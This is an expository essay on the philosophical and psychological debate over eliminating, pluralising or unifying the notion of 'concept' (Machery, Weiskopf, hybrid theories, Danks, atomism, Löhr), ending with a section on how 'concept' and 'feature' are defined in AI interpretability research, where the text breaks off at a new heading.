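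In the online discussion *Some Comments on Doing Without Concepts* (2009), Machery reported that Malt and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad both basically agreed that psychology should drop the term, though for reasons very different from his own. The three also disagreed about what should replace it. Harnad's *Eliminating the "concept" concept* (2010) proposes replacing concepts with sensorimotor category-detectors, some inborn and some learned, and with category names, which people can combine into definitions and descriptions. Machery thinks this underestimates how complex higher cognition is. Malt and Sloman had argued that people construct concepts to suit the occasion, which conflicts with the default assumption. In his *Reply to Barbara Malt and Jesse Prinz* (2010), Machery defended default knowledge and insisted that the three kinds are distinct concepts.

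Most commentators on the précis rejected elimination, including many who accepted that prototypes, exemplars and theories are different kinds of concept. For example, Weiskopf argues in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts* that the evidence supports pluralism instead.

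## The pluralist case for keeping the word

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf (2009), in *The plurality of concepts*, relies on much the same kind of evidence as Machery and agrees that people typically have several concepts of the same thing. But he thinks psychologists should keep talking about concepts. He identifies concepts by their role in psychological explanations, as mental representations that people use to categorise things and draw inferences about them, and that they can combine into longer thoughts, as they combine "angry", "black" and "cat". Any representation that has this role is a concept, so if several kinds of representation have it, there are several kinds of concept.

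Philosophers call a class like this a functional kind because its members are grouped by what they do, not what they are made of. Clocks are an example, since some run on springs and others on quartz crystals.

Like Machery, Weiskopf blames the long dispute between theories on the assumption that all concepts must be the same kind of representation. For instance, the fact that nobody can picture justice is a good objection to the claim that all concepts are mental images, but it doesn't show that none are.

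### Why one kind of representation is not enough

Some of Weiskopf's evidence concerns ideals, which are not among Machery's three kinds. An ideal is stored information about the best possible member of a category, which may not exist. The ideal diet food might have no calories, though typical diet foods have some. Barsalou found that for categories people form around a goal, such as camping equipment, closeness to the ideal predicts which items people consider good examples, but closeness to the average hardly does. Experts also use ideals for natural categories. Tree experts consider a tree a better example if it is tall and not "weedy". People still compare things with stored information in these cases, but that information is not a prototype.

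Causal knowledge is a bigger problem for prototype theories. Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett taught people about categories in which one feature causes three others, then asked them to judge whether objects belonged. When an object lacked the cause, people were generally less likely to accept it as a member if it had more of the effects. A simple prototype theory predicts the opposite, because every typical feature should count in an object's favour.

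Although that result might suggest that all concepts are causal models (Weiskopf's name for roughly what Machery calls theories), Weiskopf concludes that people also use at least prototypes, exemplars and ideals. He sees no reason to think that people use causal models to recognise things by sight, where similarity to a prototype may matter more.

### How the situation selects a concept

Weiskopf illustrates his view with an imaginary person called Amira. She remembers many particular cats, knows what cats are typically like, believes that something inside them makes them cats, and knows that they purr when happy. She cannot bring all of this to mind at once. The part active in her working memory at a given moment is one of her cat concepts.

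Several experiments suggest that the task affects which portion people use. Bruce Whittlesea and colleagues showed people two items and asked which one belonged to a category. People relied on exemplars when the items were side by side, which emphasised their differences, and on prototypes when the items were in a column, which emphasised what they shared.

The way people learn a category also affects what they store about it. Takashi Yamauchi and Arthur Markman had one group learn categories by sorting items and another learn the same categories by working out an item's missing features. The first group stored information about particular members, especially exceptions, and the second stored information about the average member. Each group later did better on the kind of task it had practised, although Weiskopf warns against exaggerating the difference.

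Weiskopf takes such findings to show that the conceptual system is adaptive, meaning that people tend to use the kind of representation that suits the task. Yamauchi and Markman's results partly support this. Whittlesea's experiment shows that the layout changed what people used, but not that the change helped them.

These findings are also awkward for Machery, who says that default knowledge is essentially what people retrieve in every context. If the layout of two pictures determines whether people retrieve exemplars, exemplars are not default knowledge and do not meet his definition of a concept. He could reply that people retrieve both kinds of information but use only one. Weiskopf doesn't need this reply because he does not require concepts to be defaults, though he allows that prototypes may be the default for most people.

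He adds that the mind often represents one thing in several ways. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed that people represent numbers as positions on an approximate number line, as number words and as Arabic numerals, and that different tasks use different representations.

### What the different kinds have in common

The fact that several kinds of thing can do the same job doesn't by itself justify a scientific term for them. Weiskopf is willing to set defining traits aside, so he looks for further generalisations that hold whichever kind of concept a person is using. He offers four sorts.

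The first concerns logical inference. Someone who thinks that Sophie is a black cat can infer that Sophie is a cat, whether they represent cats with a prototype or a causal model. Weiskopf argues that a single process probably handles all such inferences. But this may not be much of a discovery, because he already defines concepts as representations that people can combine into structured thoughts.

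His second example, how people combine concepts, is more convincing. People think of wooden spoons as large, although they don't think of spoons or wooden things as typically large. They probably remember particular wooden spoons. They also expect a carpenter with a Harvard degree not to be materialistic, although they don't expect this of carpenters or Harvard graduates in general. Here they seem to reason about why a Harvard graduate would become a carpenter. So combining concepts can draw on both exemplars and causal knowledge, and Machery himself accepts that one process seems to use all three of his kinds.

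Weiskopf also points out that people use some kinds of concept to acquire others, as when they form a prototype from remembered exemplars. Machery objects to a related argument on the grounds that the kinds have no fixed order of acquisition. But Weiskopf's point does not depend on a fixed order, only on the kinds belonging to a system in which one can help build another.

The fourth sort of generalisation concerns memory. Amira needs to keep track of which of her concepts are about cats, so Weiskopf proposes that these concepts are linked in memory. He admits that his account of how the links form is partly speculative. The same storage and retrieval processes may also handle everything else in long-term memory, in which case the generalisation is about memory and not about concepts in particular.

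The psychologist James Hampton (2010), in *Concept talk cannot be avoided*, argues that psychologists need the word to study how prototypes, exemplars and theories interact. He says that when people combine "pet" and "fish", they combine concepts, and that the three kinds appear only in a more detailed description. Machery replies that psychologists can simply ask how prototypes, exemplars and theories work together. Machery seems right that they can ask this without the word "concept", but he assumes they already know which kinds to ask about.

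### Whether "higher cognition" already presupposes concepts

In his 2010 commentary on Machery, Weiskopf argues that psychologists cannot do without the notion of a concept even if they stop using the word. The argument has six steps:

1. If psychologists drop "concept", they will have to talk only about prototypes, exemplars and so on.
2. But representations of these kinds may also occur outside thought. Vision researchers, for example, speak of "perceptual prototypes".
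3. The prototypes people think with differ from perceptual ones. People can combine them freely with other concepts, and can form them for categories that they cannot perceive.
4. So psychologists need some way to pick out the prototypes that belong to thought. Machery does this by saying that people use them in higher cognition.
5. This raises the question of what makes a capacity "higher". A tempting answer is that the higher capacities are the ones that involve concepts.
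6. If that is the answer, psychologists need the notion of a concept just to decide which representations to compare.

Machery could answer with his substitute phrase, "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition", but that alone does not avoid the argument, because the phrase still contains the word "higher". In his reply to the commentaries, Machery concedes that he left the notion of a higher capacity vague. He answers other points of Weiskopf's, but not this argument.

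He could replace "higher cognition" with a list, such as categorisation, induction, planning and understanding language. This would be enough for most experiments, since psychologists rarely disagree about whether induction belongs on the list. But a list wouldn't settle unclear cases, such as recognising a bird at a glance, which is a kind of categorisation and also a kind of perception.

A better answer would explain "higher" without mentioning concepts, and Weiskopf's own work suggests how. In the commentary, he says that creatures with concepts think flexibly, in ways that depend little on what they are perceiving, and freely combine information from different domains. In *Architecture of Higher Thought* (2020), he analyses higher capacities in terms of three "functional profiles", with conceptual thought as the main example. If such a description works, an eliminativist can use it to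 say which capacities are higher, and the fifth step fails.

An eliminativist who gave this answer would still pick out a class of representations by what they do, and that class would be close to what Weiskopf calls concepts. So Weiskopf's argument gives psychologists a good reason to keep distinguishing representations used in thought from those used only in perception, but it does not show that they need the word "concept" to do so.

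Machery doubts that the ability to combine freely is a good way to draw this line. He imagines that people can combine some of their prototypes with only a few other representations, but use them for categorisation and induction much like the rest. He thinks it would be arbitrary to deny that these are concepts. He also doubts that psychologists would learn much by dividing animals into those with concepts and those without. He would prefer them to ask which species have prototypes and how each species uses them.

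### Other ways of dividing the field

Some philosophers agree that there are several kinds of concept but think Machery has picked the wrong ones. Piccinini and Scott (2006), in *Splitting Concepts*, offer two arguments for a different division. The first is that psychologists need different kinds of representation to explain different abilities. Understanding language, for example, may require a special kind. The second is that psychologists need different kinds of representation to explain how people respond to different kinds of category. The concepts people use in mathematics, for example, may not depend on similarity as the concept of a dog does. Piccinini and Scott say that whether either argument is sound is an open empirical question.

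Machery objected that people classify typical members of a category faster than atypical ones whether or not the category has a name, which suggests that concepts of named and unnamed categories are of the same kind. Piccinini (2009), in *Two Kinds of Concept*, replies that people have two concepts of a named category. One is an implicit concept, similar to a prototype but with some causal information, which explains why people classify typical members faster. The other is an explicit concept, which people can use in language and which may include a definition.

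One piece of evidence is a study in which Malt and colleagues showed 60 containers to speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish. The three groups divided the containers up differently when naming them, but sorted them by similarity in much the same way. Piccinini suggests that people used explicit concepts to name the containers and implicit ones to sort them. The study doesn't establish this, because people could have one body of knowledge about containers and also know their language's naming conventions.

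Piccinini argues more broadly that explicit and implicit processes dissociate, meaning that one can fail while the other stays intact. People with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain cannot recall new experiences but can still learn new skills. He acknowledges that such cases suggest two systems but do not prove that the systems contain different kinds of concept. He bases that further claim on language. Understanding "No grandmother is a judge" requires representations that fit into a grammatical structure and work with words like "no". Implicit concepts, which humans presumably share with other animals, don't seem to have these features.

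This division differs from Machery's because prototypes and the simpler kinds of causal knowledge can belong to a single implicit concept, and sets of exemplars are not concepts of general categories. Piccinini says he remembers no particular lily or iguana, yet he has concepts of both. He also thinks people remember far too many other people to compare each new person with all of them.

The philosophers Pierre Poirier and Guillaume Beaulac argue that if psychologists follow Machery's proposal and replace "concept" with a list of different bodies of information, the list should include definitions too. On their view, people use prototypes, exemplars and some theories automatically, but use definitions deliberately. They also distinguish automatic causal knowledge from explicit theories, such as scientific ones, that control definitions.

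People may still use definitions, even though the classical theory failed as an account of all concepts. Most people would use one to settle whether a young-looking woman is a grandmother. Machery could object that knowledge people use deliberately is not default knowledge and so does not count as a concept. But once psychologists have dropped the word "concept", failing to count as one is no longer a reason to leave definitions off the list.

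These disagreements give psychologists a practical reason to keep a general word for now. Piccinini thinks elimination is premature partly because "prototype", "exemplar" and "theory" are themselves ambiguous and controversial. Gonnerman and Weinberg note that Machery himself asks whether people's knowledge of ideals qualifies as a concept. That is a useful question, and he uses the word "concept" to ask it.

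### Where pluralists and eliminativists disagree

Weiskopf and Machery largely agree about what people store and how they use it. Machery agrees that concepts are a functional kind, since he too defines them by their use, but he does not think this is enough to justify a scientific term. The two disagree mainly about whether a class whose members share a function, but not an inner structure, supports enough useful generalisations.

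Weiskopf compares concepts to animals. Octopuses, roundworms, dragonflies and humans have very different bodies, and a biologist who studies one of them needs terms that don't apply to the rest. But they are all animals, and "animal" is still a good scientific term. He thinks psychologists can likewise study prototypes and causal models separately and also study concepts in general.

The comparison with animals shows that variety alone is no reason to drop a term. But animals share a common ancestry and much of their cell biology, which explains why biologists can say so much about all of them. Prototypes, exemplars and causal models have no known common basis of this kind. Pluralists therefore have to rely on shared processes, and their best example so far is the way people combine concepts. Machery considers this a rare exception, while Weiskopf expects psychologists to find more like it.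 Piccinini thinks it is too early to say how many there will be, or how many would be enough.

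## Views on which concepts are a single kind after all

Weiskopf and Machery agree that a person typically has several concepts of the same thing. Many of their critics think instead that Amira has only one concept of cats. They see her prototype, her memories of particular cats and her causal knowledge as parts of that concept, different ways of having it, or information filed under it.

### Hybrid theories

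In a hybrid theory, the prototype, the exemplars and the theory are parts of one concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this "a more common view" than Weiskopf's, in which each is a separate concept.

Hybrid theorists need a way to tell whether two pieces of information belong to the same concept. Vicente and Martínez Manrique (2016), in *The big concepts paper*, propose a test they call functional stable coactivation. Roughly, two pieces of information belong together if people regularly activate both at once and use them jointly. Such pieces may still conflict, whereas Machery's coordination test allows conflict only if the person lets one piece override the other.

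Keil suggests that the situation affects how much weight each part of a concept gets. The linguist George Lakoff showed in 1972 that people classify whales differently when a sentence begins with "technically speaking" rather than "loosely speaking". On a hybrid theory, these phrases shift the weight between biology and typical appearance within one concept of whales. That could also explain why people accept both of Machery and Seppälä's tomato sentences. Keil adds that hybrid theories make better sense of how concepts develop as children grow up, because the causal part of a concept can gradually gain weight. On Machery's view, he says, children go through a series of unconnected concepts that somehow appear in the same order in every child. But Keil admits that nobody has fully worked out how situations set the weights. Until someone does, a hybrid theorist can explain almost any pattern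 of answers by choosing weights to fit.

Evidence that a concept's parts work together would support the view that concepts are a single kind, though some types of evidence would help more than others. Scarantino collects several examples. What people believe about a category seems to affect which features enter their prototype of it, but Machery finds the same kind of influence between separate concepts. Gregory Murphy has discussed the idea that people use prototypes when they have rich perceptual information about a thing and theories when they have little. If so, something selects the knowledge that suits the occasion, but it could equally be selecting among separate concepts or among parts of one.

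Keil's experiments on how people classify animals provide better evidence. When people judge that a raccoon altered to look like a skunk is still a raccoon, their theory overrides their prototype, so the two pass Machery's own coordination test. Scarantino notes that this pattern disappears with artifacts, so the result supports a single concept of raccoons better than a single concept of chairs.

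Machery himself accepts hybrids on a smaller scale. In his reply to the commentaries, he says that a theory of tigers may contain both causal knowledge and generic knowledge, for example that tigers are striped. People may use the two in different processes, but he still counts them as one concept because they seem to be connected and coordinated. So he agrees that differences in information and process do not by themselves make two concepts. His case for separating prototypes from theories therefore depends heavily on the evidence about connection and coordination, and he has little beyond the tomato study and Malt's work on water.

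*Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* (Rice 2016) takes a position between hybrid theories and pluralism. Rice agrees with pluralists that people have several concepts of the same category and that context largely determines which one they use. But each of these concepts typically links several kinds of information that people use in the same process. A person's concepts of cats are therefore not divided into a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory. Rice argues that this allows for more flexible thinking than Machery's account does.

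An eliminativist could accept a hybrid theory and still want to drop the word "concept". Löhr (2023) points out in *Are concepts a natural kind?* that a hybrid might be too mixed to count as a natural kind. Gonnerman and Weinberg offer an answer to this. If concepts are hybrids, psychologists can say that most concepts include a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory, but no definition. That would be a discovery about concepts in general, since it does not follow from Machery's characterisation of them. It is only one discovery, but a hybrid theorist can expect others about how the parts interact.

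### Danks's graphical models

In *Not different kinds, just special cases*, Danks (2010) defends the unity of concepts mathematically, arguing that prototypes, exemplars and theories are all special cases of graphical models. A graphical model is a graph, in which lines or arrows join some of the nodes, together with numbers that specify how the nodes depend on each other. In a model of a concept, most of the nodes stand for features, such as having wings or being able to fly.

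Theories are the easiest to represent as graphs, because some psychologists already describe them this way. The arrows run from causes to effects, so a simple theory of flu has an arrow from the virus to the runny nose. In a graph of a prototype, the nodes are typical features. Some prototype models also give weight to pairs of features, such as having wings and flying, and a line without an arrowhead can join each pair.

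Turning an exemplar model into a graphical model takes an extra step, which Medin and Schaffer's cards can illustrate. Their model multiplies similarity by some fraction, such as 0.3, for every mismatch between two cards. The equivalent graphical model describes someone who picks one of the nine training cards at random and copies its four digits carelessly. The probability of miscopying each digit is 0.3/1.3 (about 0.23), and the probability of copying it correctly is 1/1.3 (about 0.77). The first number is 0.3 times the second, so each mismatch multiplies the probability of producing that copy by 0.3 compared with a match, as in the similarity rule.

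Suppose the copy reads 1110. The summed similarities from the earlier example were 1.57 for category A and 0.6351 for category B, so:

P(original in A, copy is 1110) = (1/9) × 1.57 / 1.3⁴ ≈ 0.061

P(original in B, copy is 1110) = (1/9) × 0.6351 / 1.3⁴ ≈ 0.025

P(original in A, given that the copy is 1110) ≈ 0.061 / (0.061 + 0.025) ≈ 0.71

This matches the exemplar model's answer, and the two models agree for every card because 1/9 and 1.3⁴ cancel out. The graph has a hidden node for the original card, with an arrow to each of the four digits. If each category has only one original, its prototype, the same graph gives a simple prototype model that multiplies instead of adding.

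Danks proved that for each mathematically precise prototype, exemplar or theory account of concepts, there is a class of graphical models that match its concepts one to one. Someone who reasoned with the graphical model would behave exactly like someone who reasoned with the matching concept. He first proved this for categorisation and says the results now extend to all the abilities Machery discusses. So a person might seem to have both prototypes and sets of exemplars just because some of their graphs have one structure and some have another. Each concept is still a single graph, so this is not a hybrid theory.

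Machery replies that things described by the same formalism need not be the same kind of thing. Differential equations are used to describe predators and prey, nerve impulses, and money, but nobody concludes that these are all one kind of process. Danks tries to preempt this sort of objection by arguing that a theory of concepts should include only what it needs to explain the data. He thinks the formal structure of concepts is enough for that.

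Machery's reply is convincing but limited. Graphical models can express nearly any pattern of dependence between features, so psychologists learn little about concepts from being able to write every concept as a graphical model. The formalism would be evidence of a real kind if people also used one method of inference on all the graphs, or learned them all in one way, but Danks's proof does not show that they do either. The proof is still a problem for Machery, because if a single framework can reproduce all the behaviour, behaviour alone cannot show that people have three fundamentally different kinds of concept.

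Dissociations might settle the question, but they are hard to interpret because a model with a single process can also produce them, as Hayes and Kearney (2010) point out in *Defending the concept of "concepts"*. They describe several models that combine prior knowledge with learning from examples, including one that treats prior knowledge as further remembered exemplars. Machery answers that people don't just use causal theories to select exemplars, but also use them directly to categorise and make inductions. He also cites evidence that two brain networks are active when people have both a rule and a set of exemplars for a category, but this evidence, like Allen and Brooks's experiment, concerns rules.

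In *Developing without concepts*, Yermolayeva and Rakison (2010) look for a common process in infancy and suggest that each new ability develops from earlier ones within a single system. At three months, infants can tell a picture of their mother's face from a stranger's. By six months, they can form a prototype from a series of faces. By ten months, they seem to understand that one person's goal, such as reaching for a particular object, need not be another person's. Yermolayeva and Rakison also cite a computer model whose judgments were based on similarity after a little training and on rules after more training.

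Machery objects that an infant's representation of its mother is not an exemplar unless the infant uses it for tasks such as categorisation. He also denies that the order is fixed, citing the research on medical students. The computer model shows that one system could handle both similarity and rules, but not that people have only one.

### One function, several mechanisms

Concepts might also be a single kind because they share a function. Couchman and colleagues argue that every organism faces the same task of grouping things so that it can treat similar things alike, and that prototypes, remembered exemplars and rules are different ways of doing this. In their view, animals have several ways because the task is so important for survival. They compare concepts to a Swiss Army knife, one tool with several blades. If psychologists split up the field, they might neglect questions about the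 task as a whole, such as how language changes it or which species can do it in which ways.

Khemlani and Goodwin (2010), in *The function and representation of concepts*, use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and which procedure it uses. They think the definition of a concept concerns what the system computes. If so, psychologists can discover any number of different procedures without giving up the general notion of a concept.

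In *Unity amidst heterogeneity in theories of concepts* (2010), Edwards compares concepts to doorstops. A wedge of wood, a brick and an old printer can all be doorstops because each can hold a door in place, so it would be a mistake to identify doorstops with any one of them. Similarly, Edwards suggests identifying a concept by what it represents. A prototype of dogs and a theory of dogs would then be two ways of having the same concept, because both represent dogs.

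Edwards's comparison helps Machery, who denies that a common function is enough to justify a scientific term. Someone who knows that an object is a doorstop can infer very little else about it, and there is no science of doorstops. Even if Edwards is right about what makes two representations concepts of dogs, psychologists might still have few general findings to report about concepts.

Samuels and Ferreira (2010), in *Why don't concepts constitute a natural kind?*, think that concepts share a common mechanism, long-term memory, which would make the comparison with doorstops less apt. They list traits that Machery himself attributes to concepts, such as persisting when a person is not using them, coming to mind automatically, and having parts that are connected and consistent with each other. They argue that these traits tend to occur together because of how long-term memory works, which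 is what one would expect of a natural kind. They also point out that one natural kind can contain others. For example, gold and lead are natural kinds, and metal plausibly is too.

The example of metal shows that Machery cannot rule out concepts being a kind just because prototypes are one. But he also claims that few generalisations hold of all concepts, whereas chemists can say a great deal about metals in general, including why they conduct heat and electricity. The mechanism that Samuels and Ferreira propose does not set concepts apart from the rest of what people remember, because long-term memory also stores background knowledge, which Machery does not count as part of any concept.

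The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives concepts a more specific role in *Concepts at the Interface* (2024). On his account, people combine concepts freely when they deliberate, and each concept can also call on specialised systems, such as those for perception, movement and space. Someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door can think about it in general terms and also picture turning the sofa on its side. Shea calls this ability "plug-and-play". This role would explain why people use very different kinds of information when they think with concepts.

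In his reply to commentators in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea prefers to start from examples rather than insist on one definition of "concept". His examples are the elements that people combine into thoughts when they deliberate. If it turned out that people cannot combine these elements freely, he would revise his theory, but it would still be about the same things. He allows that there may be a sharp natural kind here, which would favour one definition. But different systems might also have the relevant abilities to different degrees.

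The commentator Sarah Fisher asked whether large language models have concepts. Shea agreed that the models he was discussing lacked many of the specialised systems that people use for simulation. For instance, they did not seem to have sensorimotor representations or a map of space. They therefore could not think with concepts in the full way he describes. But he left open whether a model that has learned how colours resemble each other could use that knowledge to run simulations. He also thought future systems might gain some of the missing abilities, for example through pictures, video or control of a robot.

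For Shea, whether such a model has concepts depends on what we take having concepts to require. If it only requires the ability to combine representations for general purposes, then young children, some animals and some computer systems may have concepts. If it also requires working memory, control of attention and access to specialised systems, fewer of them will. Shea recommends stating which abilities one means and what they explain, which an eliminativist could do without using the word "concept".

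### Concepts as symbols

Shea treats a concept as the element that people combine with others, and stored information as something the concept lets them access. Conceptual atomism, which Jerry Fodor developed, separates concepts from stored information even further. Atomists hold that most concepts expressed by single words are mental symbols with no internal structure. They think a symbol is a concept of dogs because it has the right causal or law-like connection to dogs, whatever the person believes about them.

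Kwong (2014), in *Why Concepts Should Not Be Pluralized or Eliminated*, defends atomism, the view that concepts are symbols without structure, against Weiskopf and Machery. Critics say that such a symbol cannot explain how people categorise or reason. Kwong answers that atomists can use any stored information in their explanations, so long as they treat it as attached to the concept and not as part of it. He compares the concept to the label on a file folder. For example, Amira acquires a symbol for cats, then files her prototype, her memories of particular cats and her causal beliefs under it, and takes out whatever a task requires. Experiments in which people switch between prototypes and exemplars fit this account as well as they fit pluralism, because they do not show whether the information is part of the concept.

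Kwong also argues that atomism is better than pluralism in two ways. One concerns what psychologists expect a concept to explain, which includes categorisation, reasoning and combination with other concepts. Weiskopf's own evidence suggests that people prefer causal models for reasoning about what would happen if things were different, and prototypes for quick identification. Each therefore explains only part of what a concept should, and Kwong concludes that neither counts as a concept. He argues that the concept must be either all the structures together or the symbol that gives access to them, and he prefers the symbol.

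Machery would reject Kwong's description of prototypes, since he thinks people use them for induction and for combining concepts as well as for identification. The symbol also explains little by itself. Nobody can classify an animal using only a label, so the explanation still depends on the information stored under it.

Kwong also argues that Weiskopf seems to have no place for odd bits of knowledge. Suppose Amira's only concept of cats is a remembered cat, and she then learns that cats prefer bedroom nooks to living-room ones. This belief is not a prototype or a causal model, and it doesn't help much in deciding whether something is a cat. If she adds it to her remembered cat, along with the facts that cats are active at twilight and cannot taste sweet things, that concept will become slow and cumbersome to use. An atomist can put all these facts in the folder.

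This may be a problem for Weiskopf, but Machery can simply count such beliefs as background knowledge about cats.

*Concepts versus conceptions (again)* (Rey, 2010) gives a better argument for separating the concept from the information. Someone's prototype of a doctor may be a man in a white coat, but if they found a young woman doctor in a dark coat as unintelligible as a round square, they would not seem to have the concept of a doctor. People can change their beliefs about doctors in response to evidence and still be thinking about doctors, so something must stay the same, which atomists take to be the symbol.

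Margolis and Laurence (2010), in *Concepts and theoretical unification*, bring the philosophical and psychological questions together by treating each concept as a symbol with two kinds of structure. One determines how the concept contributes to the meaning of a thought. The other includes the prototype, exemplars or theory that people use with it. They argue that this explains why a prototype, exemplars and a theory can all be about the same thing, such as dogs.

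Machery replies that a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory can all be about the same thing without sharing a symbol. On Fodor's own account of reference, a concept refers to whatever it has the right law-like connection to. A prototype of dogs can then refer to dogs because dogs reliably bring it to mind, and the other two can refer to dogs in the same way.

Machery also objects that atomists and their allies change the meaning of the word. If concepts are symbols, then psychologists are literally wrong whenever they say that concepts are prototypes or exemplars, and an interpretation of a scientific term should not make most of what scientists say with it false. This is a reasonable objection to atomism as an account of what psychologists mean, but it does not show that the symbols don't exist. If they do exist, Machery can still restate his argument about the contents of the folders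 and ask whether this attached information forms a natural kind. Atomism gives no reason to think that it does.

### Dropping the requirement of stability

Löhr accepts that psychologists are interested in stored information, but rejects Machery's requirement that people retrieve it by default. He sees two reasons for the requirement and thinks both fail. First, Machery uses stable concepts to explain why people's behaviour is regular. Löhr answers that information can vary with context and still produce regular behaviour, as long as some of it is available in most contexts. The belief that dogs bark, for example, could be available in most contexts but not all. Second, Machery says that psychologists use the word "concept" for default knowledge. But Barsalou and several other leading researchers now prefer a more flexible notion, and Eleanor Rosch wrote in 1999 that people create prototypes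 afresh "on the fly".

Löhr argues that without the default requirement, psychologists can look for unity in how memory is organised. He thinks Machery pays too much attention to what the information is about. Someone who wrongly believes that apples are never yellow could still classify apples correctly if that belief didn't come to mind at the time. Löhr therefore explains quick categorisation by which information is available in a given context. Vicente and Martínez Manrique call the relevant organisation functional integration.

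Löhr finds evidence for this integration in how people reconcile their beliefs on reflection. Someone may call a tomato a vegetable in the kitchen and a fruit in a biology class, but when they think about it, they realise that it is a fruit that shops keep with the vegetables. Their beliefs about tomatoes are therefore connected in a way that their beliefs about gold and water are not, and Löhr concludes that they belong to one concept. If someone still held two conflicting views after thinking it over, he would accept that they have two concepts.

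He also mentions a more detailed proposal by Michel, based on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors. In Michel's model, a concept is a single network that people can use in different directions. Some uses look like reasoning with a prototype or an exemplar, and others like reasoning with a theory.

Löhr shows that Machery should not settle by definition whether concepts are stable. But people could still have several concepts of the same thing without the default requirement, as Weiskopf holds, so Löhr's argument depends mostly on functional integration.

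The evidence for integration is thin. Gold and water are different substances, so it is unsurprising that people keep their beliefs about them apart. A harder test would involve two concepts of one thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of ancient Babylonian astronomers, who had two concepts of Venus without realising it. Löhr's criterion correctly counts these as two concepts, because reflection alone would not have led the astronomers to connect them. But reflection can connect almost anything a person knows about tomatoes, including trivia. If every such fact belongs to the concept, then a concept includes nearly everything a person knows about a subject, and generalisations about concepts may become generalisations about memory.

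Explanations based on availability and content are also compatible. To explain why someone quickly recognises an apple, a psychologist has to say which information was available, and that means describing its content. A shared organisation in memory does not explain why people seem to reason differently with causal knowledge than with similarity. Löhr concludes only that Machery has not given a good reason to abandon the idea that concepts are a scientifically interesting kind.

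### Where each view departs from Machery's argument

Edwards, Shea and the atomists use "concept" for something other than stored information, so they could all be right even if Machery is right that stored information comes in kinds with little in common. Hybrid theorists and Danks challenge his account of stored information, so evidence about how people store and use knowledge is more directly relevant to their views. The step numbers in the table refer to the eight-step version of Machery's argument given earlier.

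| View | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Hybrid theories | Step 3: that the prototype, exemplars and theory are each a concept in their own right |
| Rice | Part of step 3: people have several concepts of one thing, but each can mix different kinds of information |
| Danks | Step 4: that prototypes, exemplars and theories have few scientifically important properties in common |
| Samuels and Ferreira | Step 5: that concepts are not a natural kind, since the properties they share are enough |
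| Couchman and colleagues | Steps 6 and 7: that the variety of concepts counts against the term, and that its benefits do not clearly outweigh its costs |
| Edwards | Step 1: what makes something a concept is what it represents |
| Shea | Step 1: concepts are the elements that people combine in deliberate thought |
| Atomism | Step 1: a concept is a symbol, and the information is only attached to it |
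| Löhr | The default requirement in step 1, and the separation of concepts in step 3 |

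## The case for several notions of concept in interpretability

Psychologists needed decades of experiments to see how many different things they were calling concepts. The variety is easier to see in interpretability, because several groups of researchers have listed what their colleagues call concepts or features. The case for several notions of concept starts from these lists but needs further support, because a word can have many uses without causing trouble.

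### Four types of concept

The fullest list comes from Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of methods that explain a network's predictions through high-level attributes, such as beaks, rather than through individual pixels. They collected papers published between 2017 and July 2023 in leading AI conferences and journals, plus influential work that those papers cited, and left out any that used the word "concept" without giving it a definite role in a method of explanation. The remaining papers define the word in very different ways, which the survey sorts into four types, illustrating each with a network that identifies birds.

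| Type | What it is | Bird example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic concept | An attribute or abstraction that people have defined | A beak |
| Unsupervised concept basis | A cluster of similar samples that the network learns | A group of green birds |
| Prototype | A training sample, or part of one, that shows a distinctive trait | The pattern of a hooked beak, for parrots |
| Textual concept | A piece of a written description of a class | "A bird with bright feathers", for parrots |

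Symbolic concepts generally require people to label pictures, whether researchers build the concepts into a network or look for them afterwards. Clusters require no labels, because an algorithm groups pictures whose activations lie close together and researchers then look at what the pictures share. Prototypes, in this sense, exist only in networks designed to store examples and compare new pictures with them. Textual concepts often come from a separate language model that writes a description of each species, and the bird network receives pieces of the description as vectors.

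Someone could describe a parrot's hooked beak in all four ways, but each would need a different check. For a label, they would check whether the network's "hooked beak" prediction agrees with what people say about the picture. For a cluster, they would check whether the pictures share hooked beaks or something else, such as the bars of a cage. For a stored example, they would check whether it matches a new picture because of the beak or because of the leaves behind it. For a phrase from a language model, they would check whether it is true of the parrots in the pictures.

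Poeta and colleagues count prototypes as concepts because prototypes are at a higher level than the input features. That gives the survey's four types of concept very little in common, since much else that a network computes is also at a higher level than the input features. They also used one search query for papers on "concept-based" or "prototype" methods, so they were bound to find prototypes.

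Other definitions conflict more directly. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) report in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that the most common definition counts anything people can describe in natural language as a concept, such as "fluffy ear". They also quote a definition from Poeta's group that requires a concept to be important for the model's decisions. A network that registers wing colour but never uses it to identify a species could have a concept of wing colour under the first definition but not the second.

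### Four uses of "feature"

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks more often say "feature", and that word varies too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things it can refer to:

- a single neuron, meaning one of the numbers in an activation
- a direction in activation space
- an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which they call the dominant current usage
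- a component of a circuit, meaning a node in a small part of the network that produces some behaviour

They say that all four are internal units that researchers can intervene on, and that the ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level for analysing a network. They define a feature purely geometrically, as any subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Showing that a feature means anything requires further evidence. Researchers in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the factors that produced a set of data, start instead with the factors, which they assume exist in the world, and ask whether a network's activations reveal them.

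Researchers also don't always use the word "feature" the way they define it. When asked for a definition, they tend to say that features are the basic variables of the algorithm a network runs, like the variables in a program's source code. In practice they often mean any notable property of the input that the network represents and that they can manipulate with sensible effects, such as the language a text is in. Much theoretical work assumes that features exist and supplies them to a small network as part of its input.

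These differences affect what a finding shows. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) points out that if features are intermediate steps in a computation, a network could consist entirely of features even if many of them correspond to nothing that people find interpretable. This is impossible if features are interpretable by definition.

### The thing in the model and what it represents

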